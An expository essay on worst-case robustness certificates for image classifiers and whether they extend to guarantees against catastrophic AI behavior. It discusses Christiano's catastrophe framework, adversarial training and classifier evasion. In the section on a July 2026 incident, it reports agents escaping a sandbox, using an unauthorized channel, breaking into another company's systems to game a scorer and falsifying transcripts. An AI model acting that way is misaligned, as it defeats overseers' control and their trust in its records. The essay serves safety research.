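# Extending worst-case robustness guarantees from input perturbations to catastrophic behavior

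## What a certificate of robustness to small input changes proves

A worst-case guarantee for a machine-learning model is a claim that holds for every input in a stated set, not just for most inputs or on average. The most developed guarantees of this kind are for image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label. For some classifiers and pictures, researchers can prove that no small enough change to the picture will alter the label. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, want a much broader guarantee that no input at all makes a model behave catastrophically. Several of their proposals draw on the image work, and how much of it they can use depends on what the image result proves and how the proof works.

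### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could make another network, trained on a different subset of the data, mislabel the image. Researchers now call such inputs adversarial examples.

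In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain much of the effect with simple arithmetic. A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If it has n inputs and weights of average size w, and an attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε × w × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changing each pixel value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image, was enough to alter the label.

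Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does far less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Training on random noise gives little protection for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a small classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial images after ordinary training. Adding random noise during training left the error at 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9 percent.

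A proof about small input changes needs a definition of "small". The usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance of a given point. Under the maximum norm (written ℓ∞), the ball of radius ε around a picture x₀ contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) instead limits the total size of the change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. With an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, for example, an attacker could change one pixel by 255, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

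If the ball's radius is so small that a person would not notice the change, the right label for the centre is also right everywhere else in the ball. Labelling one picture therefore labels a vast number of others, without anyone having to look at them.

### Adversarial training and failed attacks

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it to behave well on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

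$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x a picture drawn from the data distribution D, y its correct label, and S the set of allowed changes, usually a norm ball. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer picks weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average over the data. Computing the maximum exactly would give a guarantee, because if the worst-case loss on a picture is small enough, no allowed change can make the network mislabel it.

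Nobody can compute the maximum loss in the ball exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns to the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The true maximum is at least as high as the loss at the final point. Adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

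Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the gap was small. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure of this kind in a small network that looked robust. After 200 search steps and 10 random restarts, the worst image the attack found was an eight that the network still labelled "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network labelled "two".

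Published defenses have often fared worse than that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all without proofs and all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients, which attacks use to choose the direction of each step, were missing, random or numerically unstable. Existing attacks therefore failed to find adversarial examples that were still there. The paper's improved attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part.

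The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did hold up in that study, so a failed attack is some evidence of robustness. It isn't proof, because the attack may have failed only because it was weak. A single successful input is enough to break the model, so a proof has to cover every point in the ball, and a search that visits a few thousand points leaves the rest unexamined.

### Certification by relaxation

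A certificate is a checkable proof that a model has a given property on every input in a stated set. One way to obtain it is to compute the worst case exactly. For networks built from ReLU units, which compute relu(x) = max(0, x), this problem is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, despite considerable progress, hard cases often remain infeasible on a reasonable computing budget.

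The alternative is a relaxation, which replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to reason about. If no attack in the larger set changes the label, no attack in the original set does either.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes the idea geometrically. As the picture ranges over the ball, the network's outputs fill a region with a complicated shape. Wong and Kolter enclose this region in a simpler convex one, described by linear inequalities, and bound the worst point of the enclosure. If the right label scores highest even there, it scores highest for every picture in the ball.

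The crudest enclosure is a box. Gowal and colleagues use it in a method called interval bound propagation, which gives every number inside the network a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits forward layer by layer. At the input, each pixel value lies between x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. If the limits going in have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the limits coming out have

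$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its limits are the ReLU of the old lower limit and the ReLU of the old upper limit. At the last layer each label has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the right label exceeds the highest score of every other label, the certificate goes through. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

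A verification method is sound if it never passes a model that has a real failure in the stated set. Box propagation is sound because the boxes contain every activation that a real input can produce. It is also conservative, meaning that it rejects some models that have no real failure. This happens because it treats each activation in a layer as able to vary independently within its limits, while in the real network they all depend on the same input. Wong and Kolter point out that loose limits allow the adversary to pick activations in later layers that no actual input produces. A bound is tight when it lies close to the true worst case, and the looser it is, the more models without real failures the method rejects. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether an attack exists.

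Alignment researchers have since applied relaxation to descriptions of inputs, and have also made the perturbation of activations into a training method.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Let the input be a single number x, and let there be two labels. The safety margin m is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, so the network answers correctly whenever m is above zero. The network has two hidden units, a = relu(x) and b = relu(x), and it computes

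$$m = 0.5 + a - b$$

Since a and b are always equal, m is 0.5 for every input, and no attack can succeed.

On the ball of radius 1 around zero, x lies in [−1, 1], and interval bounds put a and b each in [0, 1]. The lowest margin within these bounds has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the certificate fails. No x can produce this combination, since x would have to be at most 0 to keep a at 0 and equal to 1 to bring b to 1. The interval bounds allow it because they don't account for a and b sharing an input.

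On the smaller ball [−0.25, 0.25], both units lie in [0, 0.25], so the lowest margin is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and certification succeeds. The adversary can still choose impossible states, but none of them makes the margin negative.

Wong and Kolter's linear inequalities preserve part of the relationship between a ReLU's input and output. For a ReLU whose input x lies in [−r, r], they require the output to be at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + r)/2. The worst state they allow is x = 0, a = 0, b = r/2, which gives a bound of 0.5 − r/2 on the margin, compared with 0.5 − r from interval bounds.

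| Radius of the ball | True lowest margin | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A bound of exactly 0 allows a tie between the labels, so interval bounds certify every radius below 0.5 and linear bounds certify every radius below 1. The network is actually safe at any radius, so both methods greatly underestimate its robustness.

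Splitting the input interval at 0 removes the relaxation's error. On [−1, 0] both units are 0, and on [0, 1] both equal x, so the linear inequalities are exact on each half and give the true value of 0.5. Verifiers do this systematically with a method called branch and bound, which gives the exact answer after enough splits. But every unit whose input can change sign may need its own split, so the number of cases can double with each such unit. This is easy to handle for the two units here but difficult for a network with thousands of them.

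Another approach bounds how fast the network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius within which the label cannot flip. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound that takes little computation but is usually far too pessimistic. In the two-unit network, the hidden layer stretches a change by at most √2 and the output layer by at most another √2, so the product is 2. The certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25, smaller than either relaxation gives. The network's true constant is 0, because m never changes. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks instead build layers with a known small constant, so computing a certificate takes only one run of the network.

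### Training against the bound

A loose bound is partly due to the network itself, so training can tighten it. Suppose the two units enter the margin with weight w, so that m = 0.5 + w·a − w·b. The margin is still 0.5 everywhere for every w, but the interval bound at radius 1 is now 0.5 − w, which is positive when w is below 0.5. Reducing w below 0.5 therefore makes the network certifiable without changing its behavior.

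Certified training exploits this. It trains a model so that its worst case, as bounded by a sound relaxation, is good. Gowal and colleagues use the loss

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

where z is the list of scores that the network gives the unaltered picture and ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. The list ẑ(ε) is the worst one that the boxes allow, with the right label at its lowest score and all the others at their highest. The number κ sets the balance between fitting the data and satisfying the bound. Training on the worst-case term from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower the one and raise the other. They found that networks trained in this way adapt until the box bound, which can be very weak on an arbitrary network, becomes tight.

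This was a surprise, because earlier work had suggested that better certificates would need more precise relaxations, which take more computation. Eight years later, Kaulen and colleagues still find that training methods based on interval bounds give the best results, even though the bounds are loose. Networks trained this way are generally far less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones.

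Several of the strongest current methods no longer train on a sound bound. SABR, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, propagates a smaller box around a point that an attack has found, so its loss can fall below the true worst case. This does not weaken the final claim, because a separate check on the finished network provides the certificate. Gowal and colleagues were already certifying networks this way in 2018. They ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, tried a relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if neither gave an answer. Most tools for such checks now propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools of this type have won every recent edition of the field's international competition.

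Randomized smoothing is a probabilistic variant that avoids looking inside the network. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ corrupts the picture. Suppose that f gives the top label with probability at least p_A under this noise, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g provably returns the same label everywhere within the Euclidean distance

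$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be far too large for layer-by-layer bounds. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, however, and Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is false. This chance concerns the luck of the sampling. It does not mean that attacks succeed on 0.1 percent of the ball. The guarantee also belongs to g alone, and f may be as fragile as before.

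### The theorem

For a deterministic method under the maximum norm, a successful certificate establishes the following about a network f, a picture x₀, a radius ε and a label y₀:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y_0$$

In words, f gives its highest score to y₀ at every point of the ball. All four ingredients are fixed before the proof begins, and the proof no longer applies if any of them changes.

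The certificate covers the network f with one particular set of weights, so further training voids it. The sound methods that *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes treat f as a mathematical function and bound its full-precision value. A computer rounds as it calculates, so extending the certificate to the running program takes an additional argument about rounding.

A certificate applies to a single picture, x₀. Wong and Kolter report that a digit classifier provably has less than 5.8 percent test error against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, a bound they get by counting certificates over a fixed test set. For a new picture, the procedure has to be run again, and it will either certify the picture or flag it. Their procedure is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example within the radius. Such an example lies within ε of a normal picture that received a different label, so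 its own ε-ball contains a change of label and no sound method will certify it. The procedure also flags some harmless pictures.

The radius ε and the choice of norm determine which input changes the certificate covers. Moving a handwritten digit two pixels to the left changes many pixel values by nearly their full range. The shifted image is far outside a ball of radius 0.1, so the certificate does not cover it, even though any reader would call it the same digit.

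The label also limits what a certificate proves. On a test set, people have supplied the right answer, so the proof can show that the network gives that answer throughout the ball. In use, the right answer is unavailable, and the proof can show only that the network's prediction stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate therefore establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong at x₀ remains confidently wrong throughout the ball. They write that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

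## Catastrophic behavior as the property to be guaranteed

A certificate for an image classifier rules out a change of label within a small ball around an input. A similar guarantee for catastrophic behavior requires deciding which event a proof should rule out and on which inputs. Much of the work on this definition comes from blog posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and from people who argued with him in the comments.

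### Catastrophes and their judge

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano describes a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody would accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary training gives little protection against such events because it fits a model to the cases in its data, which may not include any catastrophes.

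In his model of the problem, an agent acts in a series of episodes. In each episode, it earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leaves a transcript of everything it observed and did. During training, a judge can look at any transcript, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. He therefore evaluates a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward the agent earns if none happens.

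The judge should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Plausibility limits the inputs that the guarantee must cover, as the norm ball does for images. Unlike the ball, though, plausibility is a matter of opinion and has no exact boundary that a proof can use. Christiano also assumes that a safe policy exists, meaning a way of choosing actions that never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

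One commenter thought this assumption rather strong. If the judge sees only outcomes, no policy is safe, because for any outcome the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. Christiano's judge sees actions as well as observations, which avoids the problem but changes what is being guaranteed. The judge then assesses something like whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause harm, so an agent that acts sensibly has not failed if disaster strikes for other reasons.

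### Low and high stakes

Many uses of AI don't need a worst-case guarantee. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. When the system starts to behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. He makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the expected outcome, provided the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up with a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a system whose total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned one, is at most of the order

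$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

With k = 10 and a million decisions, the permitted shortfall is about 10,000ρ (leaving out constants), or 1 percent of the 1,000,000ρ that the decisions could be worth together. The permitted shortfall per decision shrinks as the system runs, so good average behavior is enough. But if one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as the total value at stake. The permitted shortfall then exceeds that total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

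Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the high-stakes setting as one in which catastrophically bad outcomes are possible and avoiding worst-case failures is important. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argued that a very intelligent system with almost any influence on the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a few actions.

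Evan Hubinger shows how little a clean record proves in this setting in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post from his research at OpenAI. Suppose a model has a fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving at each step, and every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. Suppose also that steps in training and in use are independent and come from the same source. After m training steps without misbehavior, the probability of at least one bad step in the next n is

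$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

A million clean training steps followed by a thousand steps in deployment leave about a 0.1 percent risk of disaster. If the model also takes a million steps in deployment, the risk is 50 percent. The argument is therefore reassuring only if deployment is far shorter than training, which Hubinger considers hard to arrange. The risk falls considerably if it takes several bad steps to cause a disaster. But the assumption that training and deployment look the same may fail, particularly for a model that is looking for differences between them.

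### Malign failures and acceptable behavior

No one can expect a model never to make mistakes, so Christiano narrowed the target in a February 2018 post. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it is incompetent, from malign failures, in which it uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. Benign failures can do great damage, but they don't systematically work against human values. He mainly wants to rule out malign failures, and his optimism depends on this narrower focus.

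Christiano admits that the line between the two isn't always clear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches every strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small, innocent error in the prediction then steers a powerful search away from what the person wants. Christiano hopes the line will be clearer for corrigible systems, which leave people able to correct them, than for systems that aim at optimal behavior. He calls this hope highly speculative.

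Hubinger works with a related notion, acceptability, and adopts two conditions from Christiano that any definition of it should meet. First, people should be able to be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, which rules out definitions that forbid too little. Second, requiring a model always to behave acceptably should not make a hard training problem much harder, which rules out definitions that forbid too much.

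Certified training usually makes image classifiers less accurate, which gives some reason to doubt that a model can meet a worst-case requirement without losing much performance. Christiano suggests that avoiding catastrophe is a different kind of requirement. To label every perturbed image correctly, a network must follow a complicated boundary everywhere, which probably takes a larger network and more data. But a great many models might never act to break the training process, and training could look for a good model among these while keeping a wide margin around anything dangerous. The argument is plausible, but Christiano offers it as a hope, not a result.

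### Four hard cases

An honest mistake is acceptable under Hubinger's definition. If the car in Christiano's example misreads a road sign and hits someone, that is a catastrophe by the 2016 standard but not a malign failure. So a guarantee of acceptability would not ensure that nobody gets hurt. The definition also makes checking harder, because the output alone doesn't show whether a wrong drug dose came from confusion or was chosen on purpose.

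Refusals and unhelpful behavior are also acceptable, so a model that always refuses meets the requirement perfectly. This is why the definition also asks for a high average reward. Treating refusal as acceptable works when a person can take over, but not for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilators, where stopping is dangerous. In that case, Christiano's assumption that a safe policy is available would require a backup system.

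Some outputs cause harm only in combination. A person could ask for one part of a dangerous plan today and another tomorrow, or send the two requests to different models, and a checker that evaluates one answer at a time might pass both. A property of single input-output pairs cannot express this kind of harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI deployment is safe, divides a deployment into subsystems and starts with what each could do unilaterally, which leaves their joint effects to be analyzed separately.

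Finally, the harm may depend on facts that aren't in the input. An instruction to pay an invoice is routine if the account belongs to a supplier but fraudulent if it belongs to a thief. Under the "knowably" reading, the agent fails only if it had reason to suspect the fraud. But a powerful system may know things that its judge doesn't, and Christiano warned in 2016 that such a system could take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. He proposed combining people and AI into a judge more competent than the system being trained. Whether such a judge can be reliable is a separate problem.

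### The specification problem

The target now has roughly the same form as the theorem about images. For a model f, a set of inputs X and a checker C that returns 1 for unacceptable behavior and 0 otherwise, the claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad C(x, f(x)) = 0$$

For a classifier, C only compares two labels, so bounds on the scores can be enough to prove robustness. When the property is "not catastrophic", C is a person, a program or another model, and nobody can propagate interval bounds through a person's judgment.

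The set X is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Acceptability also doesn't carry over to neighboring inputs as an image's label does, because changing one word can turn a harmless instruction into a disastrous one.

In the comments on Christiano's 2018 post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that verification looks hopeless without help from other methods, because people can't write down a good specification of what they want. He allowed that verification might still transfer a guarantee from a trusted model to another model by using the trusted model as the specification. But most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, and here every query takes substantial resources. Researchers would still have to extend a limited number of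 judgments to all possible inputs.

Christiano replied that a specification faster than the model doesn't help much anyway. If the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should just take somewhat more compute. Shah conceded this, and said he had been picturing a very fast model. He thought his worry came from the belief that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. If the property is easy, meaning that any given model has a model close to it with the property, and the task is hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity, then verification might add little compute. Shah agreed that his worry was not a clear obstruction.

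The exchange left open the central difficulty of where to get a specification, because it was about the resources a specification requires. Christiano wrote that the lack of a specification looks at first like an unfixable deal-breaker. One of his proposals is to learn a slow model of the overseer and use verification to turn it into an equally reliable fast model. Another is to start with a model that people trust on a narrow range of questions and build stronger models, verifying each against a specification made from the previous one. He judged none of his proposals satisfactory alone.

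A language model usually picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing. Christiano expected that a model would still have some probability of malign behavior on any given input, and that developers would need something like a combination of several models to deal with it. A realistic guarantee would therefore bound that probability on every input rather than set it to zero.

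### From one output to a long-running agent

Unlike a classifier, which has no influence on the input an attacker chooses, an agent that browses, writes files and runs programs for hours partly creates its own inputs, because what it sees at step 50 depends on what it did at step 49. Its input at each step is the whole history so far, so the set X has to contain every history that could arise.

A per-output guarantee covers each action, given the history before it, while a whole-trajectory guarantee covers the complete transcript, as in Christiano's 2016 model. The per-output guarantee implies the whole-trajectory guarantee if the checker flags at least one step in every catastrophic transcript, since an agent that never takes a flagged step then never produces a catastrophic transcript. This holds even if the checker also flags many harmless steps.

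Probability bounds also carry over if they hold in the worst case. Suppose that after every possible history the chance of an unacceptable step is at most one in a million. A run of 10,000 steps then has at most a 1 percent chance of containing one. Across 1,200 such runs, the expected number of unacceptable steps could be as high as 12. An average rate of one in a million gives no such bound, because an agent's own actions may lead it into histories where the rate is much higher.

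Harm that builds up slowly is harder for a step-by-step checker to handle. Christiano describes a world full of safeguards where no single decision matters much, yet things deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. No piece is worth flagging by itself, but a checker that ignores them all is unsound, and flagging them all would stop the agent from working.

### The July 2026 incident

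In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and, without any person directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two of the research organization's staff and one person from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

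The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR's investigators think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents used a great deal of skill to pursue a goal that nobody had set them. This is a malign failure in Christiano's sense, which does not require any wish to do harm.

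At least some of the agents were not making an honest mistake. METR's investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they noted in their own written reasoning that it was out of scope. Giving up on an unsolvable task would have been acceptable. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and its staff contained the agents, so it was not an irrecoverable catastrophe. Malign behavior can therefore occur without a catastrophic outcome, and a guarantee against malign behavior would have had to cover this case.

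The step to flag was the first time an agent bypassed its isolation controls. The agents sent their earliest messages to each other through a tool they had permission to use, so a checker looking at one message alone would have had little reason to object. To recognize a bypass, a checker needs to know what access the task included, but it doesn't have to foresee the break-in that followed about three days later.

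People saw steps of this kind and did not stop them. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the improvised channel and getting internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to the same test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

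Automatic checkers might have done better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. Neither safeguard was active during the tests. OpenAI made these findings in hindsight, and METR's investigators did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. Flagging most dangerous actions also falls well short of a worst-case guarantee, although here a single flag followed by a halt could have been enough.

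The incident also raises problems for the definitions that the car example does not. Some agents declined to take part. Another hesitated because it had no authorization, then continued after a different agent told it to go ahead. A guarantee therefore has to cover messages from other copies of the same model as inputs, and each copy's transcript shows only part of what the group did.

Even the transcripts may be unreliable. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Christiano's judge reads a true record of what the agent observed and did, so a guarantee that relies on this judge also requires a guarantee that the record is accurate.

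One version of the 2016 framework also attaches no penalty to catastrophes during training. *Online Learning 2*, an early formal follow-up, warns that this assumption fails if a system can escape its training simulation. Some of the precursors in May happened in training runs, so the set of inputs has to include training and testing as well as customer use.

### Can catastrophe avoidance be a separate requirement?

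The whole approach treats good performance and the avoidance of catastrophe as two requirements. A critic in another of Christiano's comment threads wrote this out as a score for a policy π:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim p,\ a\sim \pi(o)}\left[f(o,a)\right] - \max_{o\in O}\, c(o,\pi(o))$$

The first term is the average performance f over observations o drawn from a distribution p, with actions a chosen by the policy. The second subtracts the worst value of a catastrophe measure c over all possible observations. The critic doubted that a high score would generally give people what they want, because the value of one decision often depends on others. For example, a wrong character matters a great deal in an otherwise correct program but not at all in one that is already broken. Similarly, if several copies of an agent need to meet in the same place, the value of each copy's choice depends on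 where the others go.

A related objection concerns large tasks such as helping to prevent nuclear war. Developers can divide the work into many small decisions and use voting to correct random errors, but copies of a flawed model are likely to make the same errors, so voting doesn't help. On this view, avoiding catastrophe is part of all the reasoning the system does, and developers can't separate it out as a bounded problem.

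Christiano answered that the catastrophe term is meant to keep a few decisions from mattering so much that average performance is uninformative about them, not to capture how decisions depend on each other. The overseer handles that dependence by scoring each decision on its marginal effect. For example, it can penalize a first mistake according to what it expects to follow. He conceded that this doesn't work in every case. He aims to avoid the failures he considers failures of alignment, and he added that any rival system faces the same difficulties with long-term planning.

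OpenAI's account of the July incident gives the critics some support. The company wants agents that persist at hard problems, and it notes that finding hidden shortcuts can be the desired behavior, which makes the boundary difficult to draw during training. The same persistence led agents to act outside their permitted bounds. Still, a checker could have recognized the decisive step by verifying whether anyone had granted the access, without judging the rest of the agent's reasoning. The critics' objection is much harder to answer when harm accumulates through many small actions, because no single step is decisive.

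## What adversarial training on concrete inputs can and cannot show

Developers can also use adversarial training against unacceptable behavior, with a checker to confirm each failure. The adversary, human or automated, is no longer confined to a norm ball and can use any input that someone could actually feed to the model.

Because the method requires an actual input, every failure it finds is real if the checker is right, and it never rejects a safe model, whereas interval bounds rejected the safe two-unit network. The method is not sound, though, because failing to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists, just as with images.

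### A filter for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) tried the method on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. The system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that introduced no new physical injury. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but it gave a rule that ordinary people could check and no program could. Without a formal definition of failure, the system's robustness could not be proved.

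A language model tuned on fan fiction generated sentences. A smaller classifier scored how likely each one was to contain an injury, and the system sampled sentences until the classifier accepted one. The team counted every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

The classifier learned first from 166,210 story fragments that paid contractors had labelled. The team then attacked it in three ways:

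- Contractors wrote fragments by hand, aiming for an injury that the classifier scored below 5 percent.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these fragments, and contractors labelled the results.
- Contractors edited existing injurious fragments with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score.

Together the attacks added 18,910 labelled fragments to the training data. The team let the contractors write sentences that the generator would hardly ever produce, because a powerful misaligned system might one day try to get around its filter.

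For the final tests, the team chose a strict cutoff, rejecting any sentence with a score above about 0.2 percent. The filter then discarded 50 to 60 percent of the proposed sentences. To check whether this lowered quality, the team asked human raters to compare filtered with unfiltered sentences. The raters preferred the filtered ones about 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss in quality.

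| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test fragments the classifier missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated injury rate of the filtered system | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without a filter, 2.4 percent of the generator's sentences contained an injury. Nearly all the improvement on ordinary prompts therefore came from the first classifier and its strict cutoff. The difference between 0.003 and 0.002 percent is not meaningful, because each estimate rests on two missed fragments. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their error bars were probably too narrow.

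Adversarial training did roughly double the time an attacker needed to find a failure. The final classifier also caught most of the fragments that contractors had aimed at earlier versions. But fragments aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining failures had existed from the start.

The study also shows why an adversary is useful. The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would have required labelling 30,000 sentences, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the tool found one for about $8.

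### The team's later assessment

The team set out to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing", and the team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive.

After the team published the paper, one member attacked the final classifier with the rewriting tool. In about 40 minutes he produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent, well under the cutoff. So adversarial training had not removed all blatant failures.

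The team found part of the reason in a follow-up check. With an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent, the classifier labelled more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-assisted fragments as harmless, although contractors had judged most such fragments injurious, so it had learned very little from the attacks. The team blamed the model's small size and its own procedure. Contractors reused the same tricks and drifted toward borderline cases, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with its best tool.

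The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' fragments. If so, the doubling of attack time is weak evidence of robustness against attackers with a different style. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to find new tactics, but nobody has run that experiment.

The study is also limited as evidence about alignment. A classifier that misses an injury because it does not understand the sentence has failed benignly, in Christiano's sense. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about malign failures. The team concluded that a better experiment would use catastrophes that take skill to cause, so that a weak model would rarely cause one by accident and a capable model could avoid them simply by not trying.

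### The Nth failure

A better experiment would still face a limit that Christiano described in 2018. However hard developers test, their adversary will probably miss some failures. He illustrates this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds.

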